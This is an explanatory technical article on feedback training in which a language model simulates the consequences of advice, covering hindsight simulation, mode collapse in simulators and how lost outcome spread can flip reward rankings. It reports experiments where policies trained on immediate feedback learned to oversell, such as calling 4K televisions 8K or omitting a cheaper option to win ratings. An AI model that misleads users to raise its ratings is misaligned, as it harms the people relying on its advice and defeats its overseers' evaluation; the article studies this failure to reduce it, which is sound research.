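# Keeping a realistic spread of outcomes when language models simulate consequences for feedback training

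## How simulated consequences enter feedback training

In preference training, people or other models compare an AI assistant's answers, and developers adjust the assistant to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. In one variant, before rating a piece of advice, the judge reads an account of what happened to a user who followed it. A language model writes the account, because waiting for the real result would be slow and letting people come to harm for the sake of training data would be wrong. The judge's ratings can then only be as good as these accounts, and the chat models that developers would normally use to write them tend to repeat one typical outcome even though real outcomes vary.

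### Preference training

The assistant in training is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model's actions are the answers it might write to a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which is a language model (usually a copy of the instruction-following one) that outputs a score. Finally, the policy writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

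The link between scores and choices is a simple formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents as the common choice for such comparisons. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the judge picks the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

The chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between the two scores. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. Either way, the training signal comes from the judge's choices, so a difference that the judge can't detect can't affect the policy.

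### What the judge can't foresee

Most of the value of advice, unlike that of a poem, depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A judge who rates advice at the end of the conversation therefore has to forecast those consequences, and much of the evidence for the forecast is the answer being rated. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) to address this problem. They argue that rewarding a policy for favorable forecasts will push it toward answers that raise expectations, whether or not the facts support them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimizes for it.

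They put the difference into two definitions. Let EU(s) be the utility that the user can expect if the true state of the world is s, adding up everything that follows the conversation and counting later results for less. Then:

- foresight value = the average of EU(s), with s drawn from the judge's belief b(s | z)
- hindsight value = the average of EU(s), with s drawn from a world model P(s | w)

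Here z is the judge's state of mind after the conversation, and w is the information available to the world model. The two averages differ only in where s comes from. But z includes whatever the policy led the judge to believe, and w doesn't have to. If the world model is a language model, the developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt.

Liang and colleagues conclude from this that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, since its errors don't depend on what the policy told the user. That seems right, but removing the incentive doesn't make the simulator more accurate. If laptop batteries never die in the simulator, a judge who reads its accounts will learn nothing about dead batteries, even though this error is independent of what the policy said. The policy also still chooses which action to recommend, so training can push it toward actions whose bad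 outcomes the simulator leaves out.

### One purchase, call by call

In an invented example, a student wants the cheapest laptop that will last a day of lectures without a charger. A shop has three laptops. Laptop A costs $1,150 and its specification lists 15 hours of battery life; B costs $880 and lists 13 hours; C costs $640 and lists no battery life. The policy's prompt includes these specifications, which the student does not have.

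1. The student asks which one to buy. During training a language model often plays the student, as in the experiments of Liang and colleagues. That is the first call.
2. The policy answers (second call). Suppose it recommends C as the cheapest and adds that the battery will easily last the day. Nothing in the specification supports the addition.
3. The student decides (third call, if a model plays the part). In *RLHS* the decision is a multiple-choice question: one of the three products, or none. The student buys C.
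4. The consequence simulator writes what happened next (fourth call). Its prompt contains the laptop, the student's needs and the purchase. It doesn't contain the conversation, because the promise about the battery would make a story in which the battery lasts more probable.
5. The judge reads the conversation together with the outcome and gives a rating, or compares this case with one in which the policy answered differently (fifth call, if the judge is a model).
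6. The developers update the policy. If they use a reward model, scoring the policy's new answers is a sixth kind of call.

The rating in step 5 is called *hindsight feedback* because the judge gives it after seeing the outcome from step 4. With immediate feedback, there is no step 4, and the judge rates only the conversation.

Suppose the policy's other answer was more careful and said that C has no battery figure while B lists 13 hours, so B is the safer buy. Immediate feedback could well favor the confident answer, since it saves the student $240 and sounds certain. The effect of hindsight feedback depends on step 4. Say the battery lasts the day for 70% of real students who buy C and dies in the afternoon for the other 30%. A faithful simulator will write the dead battery in about three runs out of ten, and in those runs the judge has a reason to mark the confident answer down. If the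 simulator writes the lasting battery every time, the student who bought B appears to have spent an extra $240 for nothing, and the judge again endorses the bluff, now with apparent evidence that it was right.

Running the simulator more often helps only if the runs differ, since ten runs that all describe the same outcome are no more informative than one. When developers use the judge's comparisons to train a reward model, which then trains the policy, they may run steps 1 to 5 only while collecting those comparisons. The reward model then never learns how to score outcomes that didn't come up during collection.

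Variety can also be lost at step 3 if the model playing the student always makes the same choice. The judge's ratings, however, should be the same whenever the evidence is the same.

### Base models, tuned models and temperature

Two kinds of model could act as the simulator. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability at each position. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A *tuned model* is a base model that has also had instruction tuning, preference training or both. Lambert compares the two using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gives the name and then continues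 with governors, executive orders and calendar facts, much like a web page. A tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, answers in two sentences and stops.

The tuned model is more convenient, since one can ask it directly what happened to the student. But the base model's training should, in principle, lead it to match the proportions of outcomes in its training text. If three in ten reports of such a purchase in that text describe a dead battery, the model minimizes its prediction error by giving the dead battery a probability of about 30%. Those proportions may differ from the real ones, because people who post about their laptops are not a representative sample of laptop owners. Developers reward a tuned model one answer at a time for answers that raters like, and that reward usually doesn't require ten answers to the same question to differ in the right proportions.

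A program produces text by *sampling*, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it and repeating. *Temperature* (T) is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the next word in an account determines whether the battery lasted, and the model gives the two options probabilities of 70% and 30%. At T = 1 these are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they become about 84% and 16%, and at T = 2 about 60% and 40%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely word approaches 100%.

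Raising the temperature is a poor fix for a repetitive simulator. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that such settings work on a distribution the model has already fixed. If a tuned model gives the lasting battery 99.9%, doubling the temperature only lowers that to about 97%. Getting back to 70% would take a temperature of about 8. The same setting would apply to every other word in the account, which would stop making sense at a much lower temperature.

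### Mode collapse, spread and tilt

This narrowing is called *mode collapse*. A mode is a peak in a distribution, and *PRISM* (2026) describes the collapse as a model's outputs concentrating on a few familiar *semantic* modes. Semantic modes are peaks in meaning rather than wording, so ten simulated accounts can each have a different student in a different lecture hall and still all end with the battery lasting.

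Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is an early discussion of the phenomenon in language models. Its title originally included "due to RLHF", but the author removed those words after learning that the model in question, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had probably never gone through RLHF. So "mode collapse" is best read as the name of a symptom, whatever its cause. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of it to raters' preferences.

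For a consequence simulator, the quantity at stake is *outcome spread*: how widely the simulated outcomes of one action vary, rare bad ones included, compared with how they vary in reality. *Tilt* is a consistent lean toward good results or toward bad ones. A common measure of the total mismatch is *total variation distance*, or TV. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

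TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the true split is 70/30 and the simulator gives 100/0, both differences are 0.30, and TV = 0.30. This means that in 30% of all cases, the simulator produces a lasting battery when it should produce a dead one.

In practice, one runs the simulator many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. Jang and colleagues use 200 calls, at which even a perfect 70/30 simulator will land about 0.03 from the target by chance, so very small distances mean little. A larger difficulty is that the calculation needs the true distribution, which nobody has for most of the advice people ask a chatbot for.

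TV also mixes spread and tilt together. Suppose the judge scores the outcome of a purchase from 1 to 5, and compare two faulty simulators with reality:

| What happened (judge's score) | Reality | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student returns the laptop (2) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| It works, with a lasting annoyance (3) | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| It works well (4) | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| It exceeds every hope (5) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
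| Average score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| TV from reality | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Simulator 1's average is exactly right, so it has no tilt, but it also has no spread. Simulator 2 has the right spread, but every outcome is one step too favorable. Simulator 2 is closer to reality by total variation (TV) distance, even though its average rating of the purchase is a full point too high. Neither simulator ever produces a returned laptop. Simulator 1 needs more varied outcomes, while Simulator 2 needs its outcomes shifted downward.

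The faults are harder to tell apart when there are only two outcomes. When the battery simulator goes from 70/30 to 100/0, it loses its spread and its average rises, so the collapse also creates a tilt. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that the simulator was too optimistic and might instruct it to be more pessimistic. If it then collapsed onto the dead battery, its total variation distance (TV) from the 70/30 split would rise from 0.30 to 0.70.

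Three kinds of technique aim to restore the spread of outcomes. The first uses a base model to predict the outcome, usually through *simulator framing*, which means writing the prompt as the opening of a document, such as a product review or a follow-up interview, that would naturally go on to report the outcome. The second prompts the tuned model for several outcomes in a single reply, with a probability for each, which Zhang and colleagues call *verbalized sampling*. The third uses a base model to generate many outcomes and a tuned model to discard the implausible ones or score the rest.

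## Training experiments that show evaluators simulated outcomes

The main evidence that simulated outcomes improve feedback training comes from *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues), a January 2025 preprint published in July 2026 in the computational linguistics series Findings of ACL. They trained small chat models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, some with immediate feedback and some with hindsight feedback. Users fared much better with advice from the models trained on hindsight feedback. But each purchase in these settings has exactly one possible result, so a simulator that always gave the same account of a purchase could have been perfectly accurate.

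### Keeping the conversation away from the simulator

A policy's output can affect a judge's estimate in two ways. It can change what the user does, and therefore what happens, and it can change the judge's prediction of what would follow any given action. Liang and colleagues argue that only the first effect should count. For example, telling a student that laptop C's battery lasts all day may lead the student to buy the laptop, but it doesn't change how long the battery lasts. Hindsight feedback prevents the second effect as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

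A little notation shows how much this achieves. Let U(a) be the true average utility of an action a, and let e(a) be the simulator's error, meaning its average utility for a minus the true one. Leaving aside any credit for good manners, a policy that leads the user to a earns

U(a) + e(a).

The independence argument is that nothing the policy says about an action a can change the error e(a). An error that is the same for all actions does no harm because it cancels when the judge compares two cases. But if the error is larger for some actions, the policy learns to recommend them.

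Suppose a lasting battery is worth 1 to the student and a dead one −1. Laptop C, with its 70/30 split, is then worth 0.4 on average, while laptop B is a safe 0.7 after allowing for its price. A simulator in which batteries always last values C at 1.0 and B still at 0.7. Training then rewards the policy for recommending C, though not for lying about it. Losing the spread of outcomes tends to cause uneven errors like this, because always writing the typical outcome overrates a gamble and barely changes the value of a safe choice.

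Liang and colleagues add that the policy's own model can act as the world model. The same argument supports this, but the simulator is then independent of the policy only in a narrow sense, because both share the same errors. If the model wrongly rates a laptop's battery as good, it will recommend that laptop as the policy and describe a satisfied owner as the simulator, and the judge will have no evidence of the mistake.

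They also prove a result about how far into the future the judge needs to see. Suppose the user's reward in each period lies between r_min and r_max, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before it. If the judge sees N periods after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, this bound is 9 at N = 0, which corresponds to immediate feedback. It falls to about 1.1 at N = 20 and 0.13 at N = 40. If the judge chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, the choice probabilities approach those of a judge who sees everything. All of this assumes that the N periods on display are what really happens. The theorem covers a simulator that stops too early, but it has no term for one that writes the wrong outcomes.

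### A shop with a hidden product table

Each of the three settings has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the shop or Italian and Japanese food among the restaurants. For each conversation, Liang and colleagues draw a category and three options from it. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a laptop's memory, weight and battery life. Each feature can be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions, not counting price. The policy's prompt contains the full table of prices and features. The user knows only what they need and, in some versions, the prices, so they have to ask about the features.

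The policies were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, served as the user, the judge and the world model. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons between two services, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept another 1,200 scenarios for testing. They trained some policies with DPO and others with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

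Hindsight came in two strengths. Under *partial hindsight*, the judge learns a limited amount, such as whether the purchased item has the feature that the user needed. Under *oracle hindsight*, the judge gets the full set of facts. To check the judge's ratings against something firmer, Liang and colleagues defined a true utility:

- 0 if the user buys nothing
- −1 if the item fails the user's requirement
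- the lowest price among the options that meet the requirement, divided by the price paid, if the item meets it

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and all three on offer are 4K. The policy trained with immediate feedback described two of them as 8K, and the customer bought the cheaper of the two for $1,021, for a utility of −1. The policy trained with partial hindsight replied that none of the three met the customer's needs, and the customer bought nothing, for a utility of 0.

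### Results with simulated customers

When models were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO in the shop, got mostly top ratings but an average utility of −0.71. Since −1 is the only negative value on the scale, at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. Trained with partial hindsight instead, the same model still got high ratings, and its average utility reached +0.18. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when giving restaurant and course advice.

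Oracle hindsight added little beyond partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's forecasts are a bigger problem than missing information.

The effects also reached beyond shopping. Policies trained only in the shop were tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and on two other benchmarks that cover made-up facts, flattery and privacy. Policies trained with hindsight did better than the model they started from, and policies trained with immediate feedback did worse. Since nothing in the shop resembles a quiz about misconceptions, this suggests that rewarding a model for bluffing about televisions makes it less truthful in general.

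### Results with people

For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and divided them among ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people consulted a Llama-3-8B policy trained with immediate feedback and ten consulted one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or about the price, and received replies the policy had written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, while those who hadn't bought received no new information. Finally, everyone rated the service again.

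| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

These gaps are large for groups of 100. More of the uncertainty comes from using only ten scenarios and from the fact that participants didn't receive a real television, only $1.10 for a session of about five minutes. Still, real people got better advice from the policy trained with hindsight, which matters because a language model had done all the judging during training.

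The buyers in the study later learned the actual facts rather than a simulator's prediction of them, so the results don't measure how well a language model would have predicted those facts.

A separate study compared people's choices with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the model that acted as customer and judge. In each of ten training scenarios, thirty participants chose between two shops, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Its purchase decisions matched theirs 95% of the time. The agreement on shops is encouraging but not conclusive, because a judge who sided with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in eighteen attempts. Taking the majority also discards the disagreement among the thirty participants, so the study shows that the model can find the typical preference but can't show whether the model's choices vary as people's do.

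### Where the outcomes came from

The appendix to *RLHS* contains prompts for buying, for rating and for comparing two shops, but none that asks a model to write an outcome. This suggests that the "simulated" outcomes came almost entirely from the hidden product table. For example, the customer bought option A, the table listed it as 4K, and so the judge learned that the requirement was not met. However, Liang and colleagues note that a smaller model simulates less accurately, which would be an odd thing to say about a table lookup, although they may be referring to how well the model imitates a customer.

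Who wrote the outcomes hardly matters for the question of spread, because each outcome is certain once the table is fixed. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so the true distribution puts 100% on one result, and a simulator that repeats that result a thousand times has a total variation distance of 0 from reality. These experiments therefore could not have shown any harm from lost spread, and their success is not evidence that a collapsed simulator is good enough for advice with uncertain results.

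The experiment could have included uncertainty through the features that listings leave unspecified. A real dishwasher whose listing doesn't mention adjustable racks will sometimes have them. But Liang and colleagues treat the claim that such a dishwasher has adjustable racks as false, and their utility scale has no value for a feature that may or may not be present. If they had settled each unspecified feature after the purchase, by a random draw with a known probability, the same shop would have tested whether simulated outcomes keep a realistic spread.

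The ablation that uses the policy's own model as the simulator doesn't fill this gap. It puts into practice the claim that a model can supply its own hindsight, replacing a 70-billion-parameter world model with one of 7 or 8 billion. But the swap changes the simulator's knowledge along with any spread or bias it has, and the experiment uses the same shop, where each purchase has one correct result. A rise or fall in utility therefore couldn't be attributed to spread.

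In a failure case from the appendix, the customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Options A ($950) and B ($770) have adjustable racks, and whether C ($584) does is unspecified. The policy trained with immediate feedback (Llama-2-7B again, this time with DPO) claimed that C had them. The policy trained with partial hindsight didn't claim this, but it left B out and told the customer that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A and overpaid by $180.

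Liang and colleagues attribute this to what partial hindsight omits. The outcome shown to the judge confirms that the racks on A adjust, as promised, but includes nothing about B, so the policy isn't penalized for hiding B. This is a single transcript, and the outcome omitted a fact about another product rather than a rare result of the same purchase. But the same mechanism should apply to bad results that a simulator never generates.

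Outside such a shop, the problem is harder to avoid. No table lists what will happen to someone who changes jobs or stops taking a medicine, so a model has to write the outcome. The obvious choice is a tuned model like the one in *RLHS*, and such models tend to repeat the typical story. Tuned Llama models also lean toward happy outcomes.

### Later training on simulated consequences

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on consequences that a language model had to invent. These consequences are the effects on society when people act on an answer. The simulator is GPT-4o-mini, a small tuned model from OpenAI. From the user's prompt and the policy's answer, it lists events that could follow, then events that could follow those, one level at a time. Each event gets a likelihood of low, medium or high, a severity and a time scale. The search ends at a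 set depth, or earlier if every event on the latest level is unlikely.

The program keeps the events that rank highest on likelihood and severity and picks out groups they would affect, such as small business owners. The simulator then describes each group's likely concerns, and the policy rewrites its answer with these notes in its prompt. Sun and colleagues trained with DPO on 12,000 prompts, using the rewritten answers as the preferred ones.

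In this method, the policy revises its answer in light of the simulated events, and the training relies on the assumption that this improves the answer. No judge rates the answer by its outcome. The independence argument doesn't apply either, because the simulator must read the policy's answer to project its consequences. An answer that describes its own effects favorably could therefore bias the projection.

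Sun and colleagues found a related problem on the user's side. Before any training, they had GPT-4o compare a 13-billion-parameter model's rewritten answers with those of several other methods, using 100 cases from each benchmark. Against a method that generates multiple answers and keeps the best, the rewritten answers won 95% of the time on AdvBench, where harmful requests are short and direct. They won only 52% of the time and lost 31% on WildGuardMix, which wraps some of its requests in long fictional stories. Sun and colleagues suggest that the stories hid the harmful intent from the simulator.

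The trained policy still outperformed the other policies, but by a smaller margin. Against a policy trained on its own unaided revisions, 61% of the AdvBench comparisons were ties.

This simulator produces variety by listing several events at each step, but the list is not a probability distribution. A three-level label can't distinguish a 30% chance from a 10% chance, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their framework doesn't model the uncertainty in how events unfold. The selection also favors severe events because the purpose is to find harm. A policy trained this way therefore learns from warnings rather than probabilities. That may be fine for deciding whether to help someone cheat on an emissions test, but it is little use for deciding whether a cheap laptop is worth the risk.

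The available evidence on the simulator's accuracy isn't reassuring. Sun and colleagues sorted the errors in the projected sequences and found that 72% were failures of cause and effect and only about 1% were factual mistakes. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how common errors were. To test the simulator against a real event, they described the Volkswagen emissions scandal without names or dates, and it projected an investigation and a public outcry. But the scandal was still easy to recognize, because the description mentioned software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine. GPT-4o-mini's training data very probably covered the scandal, so the simulator may have recalled the outcome rather than predicted it.

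*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, that learn from tool responses made up by another model. The researchers could compare reinforcement learning in simulated and real environments on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, because the real environment is available, as it isn't for advice. They also generated 15,000 practice runs with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, and found that both sets worked about equally well on most tasks. That comparison changes the whole simulator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the spread of outcomes. It also concerns tools, which usually respond to the same command in much the same way, whereas people who follow the same advice often have different outcomes.

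Two short topic searches of recent preprints found no training run that varied the spread of simulated outcomes and nothing else in the simulator. Such limited searches could easily have missed one.

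## Formal analysis of what lost spread does to the reward

Even without a training run that isolates lost spread, arithmetic can show how it might reverse a judge's ranking. Suppose a freelancer asks which of two jobs to take. Advice A is to start a large job without a written contract. Nine times in ten this ends well, which is worth +1, but one client in ten never pays, which is worth −20. Advice B is to take a small job that pays in advance, worth a certain 0.2. A's average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so B is clearly better. (The example is invented, and all the calculations based on it are original, not taken from the works cited.)

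If a simulator writes the unpaid invoice with probability p, A's simulated average is 1 − 21p, which exceeds B's 0.2 when p is below about 0.038. So a simulator can mislead the judge even if it sometimes includes the unpaid invoice, for example in three accounts out of a hundred when the true rate is ten in a hundred.

### How preference training sharpens a distribution

Zhang and colleagues offer a derivation of why tuned models lose outcomes like the unpaid invoice. Their starting point is a hypothesis about raters: people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, whatever its merits. The probability that a base model gives a text is a convenient measure of how typical the text is, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

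r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + ε(x).

Here u is the true utility of the answer, π₀ is the base model's probability for it, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The last term depends only on the prompt.

Preference training usually doesn't maximize this reward alone. It also charges the model for moving away from a reference model, here the base model. The charge is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the tuned model's own outputs. A small β makes it cheap to move away. The distribution that does best under this objective has a known form:

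π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled to sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity that explains why π* is the optimum. Any distribution π scores below the best possible value of the objective by exactly β times the KL divergence from π to π*. That divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

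The rest is substitution. The typicality term contributes exp(α log π₀ / β), which is π₀ raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the π₀ already there gives an exponent of 1 + α/β, and ε(x) disappears in the rescaling because it is the same for every answer. The result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers with the same true utility, only the power γ matters. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. This applies to consequence simulators because a plausible account of a paid invoice and a plausible account of an unpaid one can be equally well written. A mild preference for typical text then determines which one the tuned model favors.

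With γ = 2, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so the unpaid invoice gets a probability of 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. A's simulated average rises from −1.1 to about 0.74, and the judge now has good reason to prefer A. The ranking flips near γ = 1.47.

This calculation applies γ to outcomes, whereas the formula applies it to whole texts. The two agree if accounts of payment and accounts of non-payment are equally varied in wording. If the bad outcome can be told in twice as many equally likely ways as the good one, each telling is half as probable, and squaring with γ = 2 reduces the total probability of the bad outcome further, to about 0.006. A stock story of ruin that always uses the same words would lose less probability.

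The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model, so the formula sharpens a distribution that has already lost whatever spread instruction tuning removed.

### The fit to HelpSteer and its units

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The more typical answer in a pair, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. On all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness,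 the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

In four other preference datasets, tested with five smaller base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating, and better answers may simply be more probable. One of the four got its labels from GPT-4, so it can't show much about human taste.

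Even the HelpSteer result leaves some doubt. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and a base model may well give the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect differences in quality. But I doubt that quality explains the whole effect, and the psychological findings that Zhang and colleagues cite also suggest that it doesn't.

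The size of the effect on a tuned model is much less certain, and nobody should put 0.57 into γ = 1 + α/β with whatever β a developer reports. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula for γ needs the weight on the log-probability of the *whole* answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so the corresponding weight is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. The difference is enormous:

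| β | γ if one ignores the units | γ after converting, for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 3.85 |

With γ = 1.03, A's average barely changes and B still scores higher. With γ = 3.85, the unpaid invoice almost never appears. Even the converted figures are only illustrative, because β also depends on the scale of the reward, which developers can change freely. The HelpSteer fit therefore supports only the direction of the effect, and γ = 2 in the freelancer example is an assumption.

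### Rival explanations of the collapse

Raters may not be needed to explain the collapse at all. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) pointed out that if training maximizes reward with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single best output, even when the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that at the usual settings it doesn't. (The paper appeared at a 2026 conference as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.)

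Their argument uses the same optimum as Zhang and colleagues. The rescaling constant cancels when one compares two outputs, which leaves

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

Small differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. β determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower probability under the reference model. In one of their examples, two good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the first is almost seven times as probable under the reference model. At the optimum, the first is more likely when β is above about 0.13 and the second when it is below.

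The two explanations are compatible, since a reward with a typicality term is one kind of unequal reward, but they predict different collapses. Typicality always pushes a simulator toward the base model's most likely outcome, while other reward differences push it toward whatever scores best, which could be an unusually vivid account of the unpaid invoice. Training the same model on preference pairs matched for base probability would help separate the two explanations, because it should remove the effect of typicality and leave that of other reward differences.

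If two outputs have exactly equal rewards, the formula keeps their ratio the same as in the reference model, at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because in mathematics or drug discovery we want every correct answer to be likely. For a consequence simulator, keeping the ratio would be ideal, because 90/10 would stay 90/10. Their remedy raises the reward of rarer good outputs until all good outputs are equally likely, which would be harmful here. If both accounts of the freelancer's job counted as good, the remedy would turn 90/10 into 50/50, making the simulator more diverse but less realistic, and give A an average of −9.5.

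Their experiments also suggest that the optimum explains only part of the lost spread. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model was already more likely to write, and that could be the optimum if 1 was likely enough at the start. But under the formula, the less likely number can never become the more likely one, so the training process must have caused any run to settle on 2.

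Several other papers look for the cause in that process or in the limits of the model:

- *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the traditional explanation, which is that this form of the KL divergence is "mode-seeking": minimizing it favors covering one peak well over covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds when the model is too inflexible to match the target, and that a flexible model can match a target with several peaks.
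- *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the inflexible case, with a reward that only marks outputs as valid or invalid. When the model can't reach the ideal distribution, a small β makes any gain in the share of valid outputs outweigh closeness to the base model, so training drifts toward narrow policies that are almost always valid.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the practice of maximizing expected reward, and the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* blames the rule for updating the model. The post proposes a rule under which an action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement.

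Supervised instruction tuning can narrow a model before any reward is used. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that the more closely models fit their tuning data, the less their outputs varied in meaning, and that more examples made this worse. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that enough examples from a human population brought models closer to that population's diversity. Both results are consistent if supervised tuning moves a model toward the diversity of its data, which is low for typical assistant answers and higher for survey responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) supports the view that data matter. It studied two kinds of model in the open Olmo 3 family that went through the same sequence of methods. The models tuned on long reasoning traces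 lost more diversity in supervised tuning, and the ordinary instruction-following models lost more in DPO.

Collapse is not inevitable. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows that KL-regularized training with a suitable reward produces exactly the right two-peaked distribution. The reward must be positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. But calculating this reward requires the true distribution, which the simulator was supposed to supply.

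*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that is possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. This isn't enough to help the freelancer, since A still wins at γ = 2, where the unpaid invoice has a probability of 0.012.

### How a taste for good news adds tilt

Sharpening favors common outcomes, whether good or bad. Raters may also prefer good news. In the shop that Liang and colleagues simulated, immediate ratings rewarded overselling, though those ratings were for advice, not for stories about what happened to somebody else. The same formula shows what would happen if the people who rated a simulator's earlier outputs had even a mild preference for happy endings.

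Suppose raters add a bonus g to the reward of any account with a good ending. The odds of a good ending are then

(base odds)^γ · exp(g/β).

The power γ narrows the distribution, and the second factor tilts it. For advice A, the base odds are 9 to 1. If exp(g/β) = 2, the bonus doubles the odds of a happy ending. At β = 0.1, this requires a bonus of only 0.07.

| γ | Probability of the loss | A's average | Probability of the loss, with bonus | A's average, with bonus |
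|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | −1.10 | 0.053 | −0.11 |
| 1.25 | 0.060 | −0.27 | 0.031 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.74 | 0.006 | 0.87 |

With the bonus, the ranking flips near γ = 1.15 instead of 1.47. Once g is slightly more than β, the bonus flips the ranking without any sharpening.

When the bad outcome is the more common one, narrowing and tilt push its simulated probability in opposite directions. If 60% of such clients failed to pay, γ = 2 would raise this to 69%, and the bonus would then lower it to 53%. The simulator would look fairly accurate on this question while being badly wrong about rare losses, so a check on near-even outcomes could miss both faults.

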